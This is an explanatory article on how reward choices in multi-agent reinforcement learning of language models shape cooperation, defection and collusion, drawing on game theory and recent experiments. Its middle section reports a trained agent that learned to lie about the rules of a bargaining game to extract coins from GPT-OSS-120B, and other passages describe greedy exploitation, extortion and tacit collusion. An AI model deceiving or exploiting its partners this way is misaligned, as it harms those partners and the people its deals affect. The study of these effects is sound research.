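# Individual, team and welfare-weighted rewards in the multi-agent training of language models

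## What does it mean to reward an agent for itself, for its team or for everyone?

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it also takes actions, such as calling a tool or making an offer, people call it an agent. Developers now run agents in groups. Several may divide up a research question, or two may bargain for different owners. Developers also train agents together by reinforcement learning, which scores what an agent did and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

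A designer who trains agents to negotiate has to choose whether to score each agent on its own gains, on the combined gains of both sides, or on a wider sum that includes the customers affected by the deal. Because the score alone determines which behaviour training strengthens, two designers who start from the same model and the same game can end up strengthening opposite behaviour.

### How reinforcement learning changes a model

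The model tries a task several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. A scoring rule gives each attempt a number, the reward. Whether a reward of 3 is good or bad depends on what the model usually gets, so the method subtracts a baseline from each reward. The result is the attempt's advantage. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numerical settings that determine its output, to make actions more likely if they came from attempts above the baseline and less likely if they came from attempts below it.

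An older method, PPO, trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs less computation because it uses the average reward of a group of attempts at the same question, 64 in that paper, as the baseline. Suppose a model answers a maths problem four times and gets it right once, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25, so the right answer is 0.75 above the baseline and each wrong answer is 0.25 below it. GRPO divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread, and gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, whether it belongs to a correct step or a mistaken one. The model becomes more likely to produce the answers that scored well and less likely to produce the rest, as the textbook *Reinforcement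 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. A cap on the size of each update and a penalty for differing from a reference copy of the model keep the change gradual.

The method also applies to agents that act over many turns. In *ECOD* (2026), for instance, an attempt is a whole sequence of observations and actions, and GRPO compares each sequence's total return with those of the others in its group.

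The advantages depend only on differences in reward within the group. If every attempt earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. A harm that the reward leaves out doesn't affect the advantages, however large it is, so training neither encourages nor discourages it.

### When the other players are learning too

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) extended GRPO to games between two language-model agents. Each agent has its own reward and therefore its own advantage. The researchers run the game K times from the same randomly drawn starting conditions and compare an agent's return in one game with its average return in the other K − 1, so that an agent gets no credit for a lucky start.

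Unlike a maths problem, a bargaining partner that is also learning changes while the model trains, so an opening offer that worked a hundred updates ago may fail now. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. Standard methods cannot account for this change because they treat everything outside the learner as fixed.

The partner is often a copy of the learner, which is called self-play. This provides an opponent of matching strength without requiring a separate model. But it can also produce an agent that does well against its latest version and badly against older ones, so for one of their training methods Piche and colleagues saved earlier versions and chose the opponent from them about half the time.

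### The weights λ and μ

Let an agent's payoff be what it gets out of the game, and its reward the number that training uses. The two need not be equal. A general reward is

reward = own payoff + λ × (sum of fellow agents' payoffs) + μ × (sum of outsiders' payoffs)

Fellow agents are the other agents in the group being trained. Outsiders are people or systems that the group's behaviour affects but whose payoffs the reward would normally leave out, such as buyers in a market where the agents sell.

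With λ = 0 and μ = 0, the agent is rewarded only for its own payoff, which is own-return reward. With λ = 1 and μ = 0, every agent in the group receives the group's total payoff, which is a team reward. Welfare-weighted reward is the general case, in which the designer chooses both weights. Setting both to 1 counts everyone equally. Weights can also be negative. OpenAI's system for the five-a-side video game Dota 2 subtracted the enemies' average reward from each hero's own, which amounts to a negative μ (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019).

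The literature writes the weight on fellow agents in several ways, and the letters do not translate one for one. The Dota 2 system had a dial called team spirit, τ, running from 0 (every hero for itself) to 1 (an equal five-way split). *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) blends an agent's own payoff with social welfare, which is taken here as the plain sum of everybody's payoffs. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) adds a share of that sum on top of the full own payoff. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), each of n agents keeps a share s of its reward and passes the rest to the others. Economists have a version too. When large investors own stakes in several competing firms, each firm may put some weight κ on a rival's profit relative to its own, and *Characteristics Design* (2026) models firms in this way. Dividing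 each expression by the weight on the agent's own payoff gives the equivalent λ:

| Work | Reward as written | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|
| *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* | (1 − α) × own + α × total | α |
| *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* | own + α × total | α / (1 + α) |
| *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* | s × own + equal shares of what others pass on | (1 − s) / (s(n − 1)) |
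| *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* | (1 − τ) × own + τ × team average | τ / (5 − 4τ) |
| *Characteristics Design* | own + κ × rival's profit | κ |

A team spirit of 0.5 puts only a sixth as much weight on each teammate's reward as on the hero's own.

Some team rewards do not break down into individual rewards. *s$^3$* (2026), a method for training teams of language-model agents, gives the whole team a reward of 1 if at least one member reaches the right answer, minus a penalty of up to 0.25 for the tokens the team used. A team that succeeds using half its token allowance receives 0.875, and a team that fails receives 0. The paper rejects a sum over agents because bigger teams would score higher merely for their size. It also rejects an average, arguing that this rewards each agent for being right itself and so encourages agents to work separately and argue afterwards.

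A developer who trains all the agents can set the weights by writing λ into the reward, but agents with different owners would need a reason to accept it. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) studies contracts under which each agent commits in advance to hand over part of its future reward. An agent that cares only about its own reward may still gain by signing, if the transfer gives the others enough reason to help it.

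### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard small example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose, at the same moment, to cooperate or to defect. Piche and colleagues use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the game is played once and each player cares only about its own payoff. If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so both players defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had cooperated.

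Mutual defection is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. If one player switches to cooperating while the other still defects, its payoff drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. Games like this, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if all do, are called social dilemmas. Willis and colleagues give the example of villagers who share a forest. Each villager profits from every extra tree he fells, but the forest degrades if they all fell too many.

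Now train both agents on the team reward. Mutual cooperation gives each of them 6, one defection gives each of them 5, and mutual defection gives each of them 2. Cooperating is now the better choice whatever the other does. (The point between λ = 0 and λ = 1 at which the ordering flips is a matter for later.)

The same reversal appears in the advantages. In this example, two agents, Alice and Bob, play four one-round games. Both cooperate in three of them, and in the fourth Alice defects while Bob cooperates. The advantage for each game is its reward minus the average reward in the other three. Under own-return reward, Alice earns 5 when she defects and 3 each time she cooperates. Her defection therefore has an advantage of +2 and each cooperative move about −0.67, so training pushes her toward defection. The team reward is 5 in the fourth game and 6 in each of the others, which gives her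 defection an advantage of −1 and each cooperative move about +0.33. Training then pushes her toward cooperation.

Bob cooperated in all four games, but under the team reward he still gets −1 in the one game that differed from the rest. Over this small batch the misplaced blame cancels out, because he earns +0.33 for the same action in each of the other three games. In a long task with many agents, however, such blame adds a lot of noise.

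### How the threat of punishment sustains cooperation

Rewarding an agent partly for the other player's payoff can lead to cooperation. Repeating the game can too, even when each agent is rewarded only for its own payoff.

Suppose the two players meet round after round, with no known last round, and value a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now. The number δ, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. Each player adopts a harsh rule, which game theorists call grim trigger: cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. If both follow it, each gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A player who breaks the rule gets 5 once and 1 in every round after that, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the rule is at least as good when

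3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. The numerator is what a defector gains today. The denominator is the gap between the best payoff and the punishment payoff. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. At δ = 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4, and the threat is too weak to hold anyone.

The threat is also believable because once both players are defecting forever, neither gains by stopping alone. The best-known milder rule is tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's previous move. Both rules are forms of enforcement, which means responding to a rival's deviation so that the rival gains nothing from it.

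Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, so what agents learn has to be found by experiment. Always defecting remains an equilibrium at every δ, and, as Willis and colleagues point out, infinite repetition adds infinitely many other equilibria without removing the bad ones. If the players know which round is last, no later round can deter defection in it. Both foresee this, which removes the deterrent from the round before, and so on back to the start. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma of Piche and colleagues, the agents play ten rounds with a discount factor of 0.9, and the team found no difference in practice between games of fixed and random length. That discount factor is far above one half, so impatience could not explain a failure to cooperate there.

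### Free-riding and tacit collusion

Free-riding means benefiting from a group's result while contributing little to it. Willis and colleagues give the everyday example of file-sharing networks, which depend on people uploading files even though some users only download. A team reward removes one motive for free-riding, since whatever hurts the group also lowers the free-rider's own reward. But an agent can still free-ride, because it receives the same reward as the agents that did the work even if it did nothing.

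Collusion is cooperation among rivals that harms somebody else, and it is tacit when the rivals hold back from competing without any agreement. Suppose two petrol stations stand on opposite sides of a road, each with its price on a tall sign. If one cuts its price, the other matches it within the hour, so the cut wins almost no customers. After a while both stop cutting and prices stay high, though the owners have never spoken. In the terms of the formula, each station has λ = 0 and μ = 0, because it gives no weight to the other station's profit or to the drivers' losses. High petrol prices are sustained by the same kind of enforcement that keeps two prisoners from both defecting.

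High prices alone do not prove that this is happening. Both stations may face high wholesale costs, or neither owner may have thought of cutting prices. To tell whether the stations' strategies enforce collusion or their prices only look collusive, an investigator has to make one station cut its price and see whether the other responds in a way that wipes out the gain.

### Training reward, prompted goal and credit

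A designer can change the reward used in training, the goal written in a prompt or the way credit is split among agents without changing the other two, though people often confuse the three.

A prompt is text that the model reads before it acts. It can change what the agent does in that conversation, but it doesn't change the weights. Training uses the reward to update the weights, and the agent need never see the reward. The prompt and the reward can conflict. In one bargaining game of Piche and colleagues, the prompt tells the agent to maximise its total points over the whole game. They also train a variant with summed rewards, which by their description differs from the ordinary version only in the reward function. An agent in that variant could thus read an instruction to maximise its own points while every update reinforces whatever raised the joint total. Telling an untrained model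 to be selfish or generous therefore tests how it follows instructions, and gives little evidence about what training on a selfish or generous reward would produce.

Once the reward is settled, credit assignment means working out how much each agent or action contributed to a joint result. The problem is already severe with one agent. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, cites a software-engineering set-up in which an attempt averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. With a single advantage for the whole attempt, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same credit as dozens of correct later steps. Only four of the survey's 56 core methods deal with several agents.

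Two recent systems use the same kind of reward but assign credit differently. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent in a team on one collective advantage and does not measure individual contributions. In *EnvACE* (2026), a single model alternates between acting and rehearsing how its environment will respond. Both roles receive the reward of the whole attempt, but each has its own baseline, so the advantage compares acting with acting and rehearsing with rehearsing. According to *Avalon-M1*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash adds a bonus for collaboration to the reward for the team's outcome, which changes the reward itself rather than how credit is assigned.

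Agents that share one set of weights can still have separate rewards. *UnityMAS-O* (2026), a framework for training groups of agents, can train one model on every role's data and still compute a different reward for each role, because it tracks which role produced which text. In self-play with own-return reward, one model likewise plays both Alice and Bob, but each player's tokens get that player's own advantage. If defecting raises Alice's return, the update makes the model more likely to defect, including when it plays Bob in the next game. The update ignores the resulting harm to Alice because it treats Bob's moves in the finished game as fixed.

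## Do the same models cooperate or defect when only the reward changes?

In the most direct experiment on this question, Piche and colleagues trained the same seven-billion-parameter model to play a bargaining game under two different rewards. Agents scored on their own return learned to defect by claiming all the goods, while agents scored on the sum of both returns learned to cooperate by leaving the goods to whichever player valued them more. But the cooperative agents lost badly to greedy ones, so the team also tried a training method meant to produce cooperation without that weakness.

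### Three games for two players

Each of the three games lasts ten rounds. One is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs given in the previous section. Language models' training data very likely includes descriptions of that game, so the researchers removed its name from the prompt and relabelled the moves A and B.

In Split No-Comm, a bargaining game without messages, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls in every round. Each item is worth either 1 or 10 points to a player, and both players can see all the values. They submit their claims simultaneously, and if the claims on a pile exceed the supply, the pile is divided in proportion to the claims. Suppose a hat is worth 10 to Alice and 1 to Bob, a book is worth 1 to Alice and 10 to Bob, and a ball is worth 1 to both. If each claims only their favourite items and half the balls, each earns 105. If both claim everything,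 they split every pile evenly and each earns 60. If only Bob claims everything, he earns about 112, which is 7 more than if he had cooperated, and Alice earns about 53, which is 52 less.

Trust-and-Split adds conversation. Two players divide ten coins, and each holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Neither player can tell who has the winning hand without learning the other's, so each sends one free-form message before claiming a share of the coins. The game reveals both hands and claims at the end of the round, so the players can detect any lie before the next round.

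The pair does best if all ten coins go to the player with the winning hand. That yields 100 points a round, or 50 each on average, since both players win equally often. If both always claim all ten coins, each receives five, so the winner earns 50 points and the loser 5, an average of 27.5. A player who claims all ten with the losing hand therefore gains 5 points and reduces its partner's score by 50.

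### Training on own return

Piche and colleagues trained models with four to eight billion weights from Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families. They used the multi-agent form of GRPO from the previous section, with own-return reward and self-play. To save computation, they trained only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter.

All the models ended up greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model's payoff began above the payoff for mutual defection and drifted down to it. In the two bargaining games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play and then collapsed to it, while Llama and Gemma started with low scores and went straight to greedy strategies. Because Llama and Gemma had little cooperation to lose in the bargaining games, the results don't show that training destroyed cooperation everywhere.

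In Split No-Comm, the greedy agents claimed the maximum of every item, including items their partner valued far more. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins.

### Training on the sum of returns

The team reports results for agents trained on the summed reward (λ = 1) only in Trust-and-Split, because a short program can play both the cooperative and the greedy strategies in the other two games. The comparison in which only the reward changes therefore covers one game and one model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with eight training runs from different random seeds.

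In that game, own-return agents earned 27.5 points each per round when they played copies of themselves, the same as two players who always claim everything. Sum-trained agents playing copies of themselves earned 49.9 each, almost the maximum of 50 each. When the two kinds played each other, the sum-trained agent earned 17.5 and the own-return agent 50.6.

The sum-trained agents had reached a cooperative outcome without learning a strategy that could protect it. Their training partners were copies that also gained from cooperation, so the agents never had a reason to punish them. They also did worse than simple honest play would have. Against a partner who always claims everything, an agent that claimed all ten coins with the winning hand and none with the losing hand would earn 25. The sum-trained agents must therefore have given up some coins that they valued highly.

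These four numbers also form a prisoner's dilemma for two companies that each train one of the agents and care only about their own agent's points. If the rival trains on the sum, a company gets 50.6 by training on its own agent's return and 49.9 by training on the sum. If the rival trains on own return, the company gets 27.5 by doing the same and 17.5 by training on the sum. Own return is the better choice in both cases, but if both companies choose it, each gets 27.5 instead of the 49.9 they would get by both training on the sum. Choosing own return gains a company only 0.7 points against a rival that trains on the sum, so the stronger incentive is to avoid losing 10 points by being the only one to train on the sum. The study did not test weights between 0 and 1.

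### Learning to exploit a fixed opponent

The team then trained an own-return learner in Trust-and-Split against a partner that did not learn: GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI, run at low reasoning effort. The seven-billion-weight learner did poorly at first. After about 50 training steps it began to pull ahead, and from then on its reward rose while GPT-OSS-120B's fell. They ran the experiment with three seeds, and each run took about 56 hours on one graphics processor.

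The learner lied about the rules as part of its method. When it held scissors against rock, it would write that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that its partner should claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this, and its written reasoning covered the arithmetic of the split without considering whether the message was true.

Agents trained in self-play had been honest about their hands, and the difference is probably due to how the partner responded. A greedy copy claims all ten coins whatever message it reads, so lying to it gains nothing. GPT-OSS-120B adjusted its claim to the message, so some messages earned more than others, and training reinforced those even though neither the reward nor the algorithm referred to deception.

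A similar run against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial OpenAI model, also ended in exploitation after roughly 150 steps, though it used only one seed because of the cost. Both targets date from 2025 and ran at low effort, so these results are weak evidence about a partner that thinks for longer or also learns from its losses.

### Why own-return training leads to defection

With the team's discount factor of 0.9, cooperation was a possible equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and yet training moved away from it.

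To see why, suppose Bob cooperates with probability x. If Alice defects instead of cooperating, she gains 2 points when Bob cooperates (5 instead of 3) and 1 point when he defects (1 instead of 0), for an average gain of 1 + x.

She pays for this in the next round, if at all. Suppose Bob cooperates with probability p after she has cooperated and with probability q after she has defected. Suppose also that Alice cooperates in the next round either way. Bob's cooperation is then worth 3 points to her, discounted by 0.9. Cooperating now pays only if

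0.9 × 3 × (p − q) ≥ 1 + x

If Bob cooperates almost all the time, x is close to 1 and the difference p − q has to be at least 0.74. Tit-for-tat easily meets this condition, because p is 1 and q is 0. A partner that cooperates 90% of the time after cooperation and 60% of the time after defection does not, because the difference is only 0.3. Alice gains 1.9 by defecting against this partner and loses 0.81 in the next round, so her defections score above the baseline and training makes them more likely.

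The starting model therefore has to retaliate sharply as well as cooperate, and the drift toward greedy play suggests that the starting models did not retaliate sharply. Once the drift begins, it reinforces itself because the partner is a copy of the learner. As the learner defects more, the partner cooperates less, even after a cooperative move. The gap between p and q shrinks, which removes whatever reason there was to cooperate. When both always defect, a single cooperative move loses 1 point and gains nothing in return.

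Own-return training strengthens half of tit-for-tat. Agents readily learn to defect against a defector, because doing so earns more points immediately. The other half, returning to cooperation when the partner does, loses points in the round where it happens. Its benefit would come later, as the partner learned over many games that cooperating with this agent earns more points. But that benefit depends on changes in the partner's weights, and the update counts only the points in games already played. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent that updates this way a "naive learner" and notes that in simple repeated games such learners often end in mutual defection.

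Training models on their own return does not always lead to defection, and the choice of training partners can change the outcome. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models, far smaller than language models, on their own return in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Agents that played only against other learners ended up defecting against each other, while agents that played half their games against simple strategies with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating ended up cooperating with each other.

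An agent that meets many kinds of partner, without being told which, has to work out during the game whom it is facing and adapt. This makes it vulnerable to extortion, because a partner can behave so that cooperating is the agent's best reply while keeping the larger share of the points. The Google team confirmed this by freezing an adaptive agent and training a new one against it, which learned to extort it. When they then trained two extortionate agents against each other, each pushed the other toward cooperation. When they told agents at the start whom they were playing, which removed the need to work it out, the agents defected.

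Piche and colleagues tried a weaker form of variety, training agents against saved earlier versions of themselves. With own-return reward, the agents still became greedy in all three seeds. Perhaps these earlier versions are too similar to the agent to force it to adapt, but nobody has tested this by running the Google set-up on large language models.

### Taking the other player's learning into account

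Researchers have worked on this problem for years under the name opponent shaping, which means choosing one's behaviour partly for its effect on what the other player learns. LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) introduced the idea in 2018. A LOLA agent calculates how its behaviour will change its opponent's next update and includes this effect in its own update. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that independently trained agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma kept defecting, while LOLA agents, to their designers' surprise, learned tit-for-tat.

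An agent that shapes how its opponent learns can exploit that opponent or cooperate with it. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), agents that accounted for others' learning extorted naive learners and cooperated only with agents like themselves. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applied the idea to trained language models. In some repeated games, including the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaping agent steered its learning opponent toward outcomes that favoured the shaper. In others, including a modified prisoner's dilemma, it steered both players toward an outcome good for both.

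LOLA is impractical for language models because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of weights. Piche and colleagues therefore used Advantage Alignment, a less compute-intensive method that Juan Duque and colleagues had designed for small neural networks.

### How Advantage Alignment works

Advantage Alignment leaves each agent's reward as its own return. What it changes is the number by which training multiplies each action. Let Aₜ be Alice's advantage in round t and Bₜ be Bob's advantage in the same round. Ordinary own-return training uses Aₜ alone. Advantage Alignment uses

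Aₜ + βγ × Bₜ × (γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + γ³Aₜ₋₃ + …)

The brackets contain the sum of Alice's advantages in earlier rounds. The discount γ, which is slightly below 1, gives recent rounds more weight. The sum is positive if Alice has been doing better than usual and negative if she has been doing worse. The coefficient β sets the strength of the extra term, and β = 0 gives ordinary own-return training.

The extra term multiplies how Alice has fared by how her present action affects Bob. Training therefore strengthens actions that help Bob if she has fared well, and actions that hurt him if she has fared badly.

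The prisoner's dilemma experiments used β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. If Alice has played one round with an advantage of +1, the bracket is 0.9, and the multiplier on Bob's advantage is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.4. If cooperating would now give Alice an advantage of −0.5 and Bob one of +2, training on own-return reward would discourage it. Advantage Alignment gives it a credit of −0.5 + 0.81 = +0.31, so training encourages it. If Alice's first-round advantage had instead been −1, the credit would be −0.5 − 0.81 = −1.31, which would discourage cooperating more strongly than own-return reward would.

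If Alice's reward included Bob's payoff with a fixed weight λ, her advantage would be Aₜ + λBₜ. Advantage Alignment has the same form, except that the weight changes from round to round and can become negative. An agent trained on the sum of both payoffs values its partner's points as much as its own however the partner behaves, whereas an Advantage Alignment agent learns to help its partner when things go well and harm it when they go badly, which amounts to enforcement.

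Duque and colleagues derived the formula by assuming that an opponent is more likely to choose an action the greater the return from that action. If Bob learns from his returns, Alice can influence him by making sure he does well after treating her well. In the opening round the bracket is empty, so an agent's first move depends on its own return alone. Cooperating in that round therefore has to raise the agent's return through the partner's later responses.

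### How the trained agents fared

In the prisoner's dilemma, Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with a program that always cooperates. Against a program that always defects, they lost the first round and then defected. In one example game, Alice defects after Bob does, then returns to cooperating after he does.

The Trust-and-Split results allow all three kinds of training to be compared. The table shows how many points per round the row's agent scores when it meets the column's partner.

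| | Own-return partner | Sum-trained partner | Advantage Alignment partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-return agent | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Sum-trained agent | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment agent | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

Against an Advantage Alignment partner (last column), training on own return earns 30.0, unconditional cooperation 37.1 and Advantage Alignment 41.6. So if both companies in the earlier example trained their agents with Advantage Alignment, neither would gain by switching to one of the other two methods. But own return is still the best reply to own return (first column). Advantage Alignment therefore adds a good equilibrium without removing the bad one, and the companies could end up in either.

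Advantage Alignment agents don't match the 49.9 of sum-trained pairs, and they take some advantage of partners who never punish. The same happened in Split No-Comm, where they earned 109.8 each when paired with each other, about 86% of the maximum and well above the 82.5 that two greedy players earned. Against an unconditional cooperator, they earned 134 and the cooperator earned 102.7. Against a greedy program, they earned 82.0 and the program earned 86.5. When an unconditional cooperator faced the greedy program, the cooperator earned 68.3 and the program earned 141.7.

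A tougher test is to let an opponent train to beat the agent, as the own-return learner had done with GPT-OSS-120B. In Trust-and-Split, an own-return learner trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, with eight seeds. The learner found no way to exploit the agent and learned to cooperate. This is good evidence that the agent's strategy enforces cooperation, because the learner was rewarded only for its own return and was free to learn to defect.

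Prompting did not achieve the same result. The researchers told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat and explained what cooperating and defecting meant in each game. The model played tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate robustly in the bargaining games.

### Which parts of the method matter

Piche and colleagues removed the components one at a time to measure what each contributed, and trained each version with three random seeds. The figures are average points per round when an agent plays with copies of itself.

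| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No saved older opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No grouping of games by starting conditions | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No alignment term (β = 0) | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Removing the alignment term makes the agents greedy again in every game. Training against older opponents matters only in Split No-Comm, where the agents turn greedy without it. Grouping matters only in Trust-and-Split. Without it, training cannot separate the effect of a good move from that of a lucky hand, and learning stalls near the level of the untrained model. Grouping makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma because that game has no random starting conditions.

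The strength β also has to be tuned, and the researchers chose a different value for each game after trying 0.5, 1 and 2. If β is too small, the agents become greedy. If it is too large, an agent can gain by doing badly itself and then harming its partner, because the extra term is a product and two negative numbers multiply to a positive one.

### Failed runs and what the method requires

With this method, two of the eight runs in each bargaining game ended at the payoff for constant defection, and one run in the prisoner's dilemma was unstable. These failures explain much of the shortfall from the maximum. For example, if two runs in Trust-and-Split earned 27.5, the other six must have averaged about 46 to produce the reported mean of 41.6.

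The cause seems to have been partly technical. In the bad runs, the probabilities the model assigned to its own words during play diverged from those the training code computed for the same words. The updates then became unreliable, and the model stopped following the required answer format.

The team also trained Olmo3 7B Instruct on Trust-and-Split, using the settings they had chosen for Qwen. All three runs broke down, with the output becoming increasingly random and malformed after about 400 steps. Different settings might have prevented this, since the team did no tuning for Olmo3. There is evidence from three model families that own-return training produces greedy agents, but from only one that Advantage Alignment prevents this.

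The formula also contains Bob's advantage, so whoever trains Alice must know during training how well each of her moves turned out for Bob. The finished agent doesn't need this information. Two rival companies would have to share data on what their agents earn, which they may have good reasons not to do. A single developer who trains both agents already has this data but could simply train them on the sum of their rewards, so Advantage Alignment is worth the extra trouble mainly when the agents will later interact with agents they weren't trained with.

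Lee and colleagues try to remove this requirement. They train a small network to act as a learning rule, which updates an agent's strategy after each match using only the agent's own experience and payoff table. In a tournament across five small games, their rule had the best average score, ahead of methods that can see the opponent's strategy. But the rule itself was trained partly on a team reward. In the training matches where it played itself, which made up 40% of the initial mix, the researchers credited both players with the average of their payoffs. The method has not yet been tried on a language model.

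### How cooperative are models before this training?

Training a model on its own return penalizes cooperating without retaliating against defection, so the model's behavior before this training matters. Several studies have measured that behavior by prompting models to play the games without training them on the games.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had sets of seven copies of a model play a public-goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. Each agent also received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's pool, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among the group's members. If all seven chose the same group, a contributed token returned 1.6 tokens to the group but only about 0.23 to the agent that gave it. The prompts described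 the rules but suggested no goal.

The researchers count a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average and never free-rode, while OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, contributed 5.4 and free-rode in 69% of cases. The researchers conclude that reasoning models struggle to cooperate, and o1-mini did describe free-riding as the best strategy in its written justifications. But the pattern is uneven, since o3-mini free-rode in 7% of cases at low reasoning effort, never at medium effort and in 30% at high effort. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort also come from single runs. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI and date from early 2025 or before, so it is hard to separate the effect of reasoning from everything else OpenAI did to them.

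Later work suggests that cooperation varies with the provider and with other stages of training. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's frontier models cooperate more often than not even in the final round of a repeated game, when nobody can retaliate. People typically cooperate in that round only 10 to 20% of the time. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven small open models at three stages: after pretraining, after imitation of example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. None of this training involved the games. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where agents could see the last forty rounds, the pretrained models cooperated about 54% of the time, the imitation-trained ones about 14% and the final ones about 10%.

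Most of that drop comes before any reward is introduced, so reinforcement learning cannot be the main cause. The 54% looks more like random choice than goodwill, because it hardly moved when the researchers changed the payoffs.

Cooperation may fall further in larger groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies for social dilemmas, under either selfish or collective instructions, and then turn them into code. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever set-up had earned its user more. No model's weights changed, but the copying favours a user's own payoff, much as own-return training does. In a public-goods game with groups of 4, about 40% of users ended up with collective instructions, and the population achieved 65% of the possible welfare. With groups of 64, those figures fell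 to 11% and 4%.

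## How much must an agent value others before it cooperates?

Piche and colleagues trained agents only at the ends of the scale, λ = 0 and λ = 1. A designer might prefer a weight in between, since agents trained on the full sum lose badly to selfish ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, simple arithmetic gives the weights at which an agent's best choice changes.

### The thresholds in the prisoner's dilemma

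Suppose Alice's reward is her own payoff plus λ times Bob's. With the payoffs used so far, she receives:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3 + 3λ | 5λ |
| Alice defects | 5 | 1 + λ |

If Bob defects, cooperating is at least as good for Alice when 5λ ≥ 1 + λ, which means λ ≥ 1/4. If Bob cooperates, cooperating is at least as good for her when 3 + 3λ ≥ 5, which means λ ≥ 2/3.

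Each threshold equals the points Alice gains by defecting divided by the points Bob loses as a result. If Bob cooperates, she gains 2 points by defecting and he loses 3. If Bob defects, she gains only 1 and he loses 4, so a much smaller weight is enough to make her cooperate.

Defecting is always better when λ is below 1/4, and cooperating is always better when it is above 2/3. In between, each agent prefers to do the opposite of the other. At λ = 0.5, for example, Alice gets 5 by defecting against a cooperator and 4.5 by cooperating, but against a defector she gets 2.5 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. The game then has two equilibria in which one agent defects while the other cooperates. The agents' unweighted payoffs total 5 in each, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation.

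Copies of one model may have difficulty settling into opposite roles because they behave alike when given the same input. In a one-round game, cooperating and defecting have equal expected weighted reward when the model cooperates with probability (4λ − 1)/(1 + λ). This probability rises from 0 at λ = 1/4 to 2/3 at λ = 0.5 and 1 at λ = 2/3. In theory, raising λ in self-play should therefore increase cooperation gradually within this range.

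An intermediate weight does not protect an agent from exploitation. With λ = 0.5, Alice's best reply to a partner that always defects is to keep cooperating, although she gets 0 and the partner gets 5. Grim trigger also stops working above λ = 1/4, because each player would rather cooperate than carry out the threat of permanent mutual defection. Below 1/4 the threat remains believable, and a small weight makes cooperation easier to sustain. The minimum discount factor for grim trigger falls from 1/2 at λ = 0 to 1/3 at λ = 1/4.

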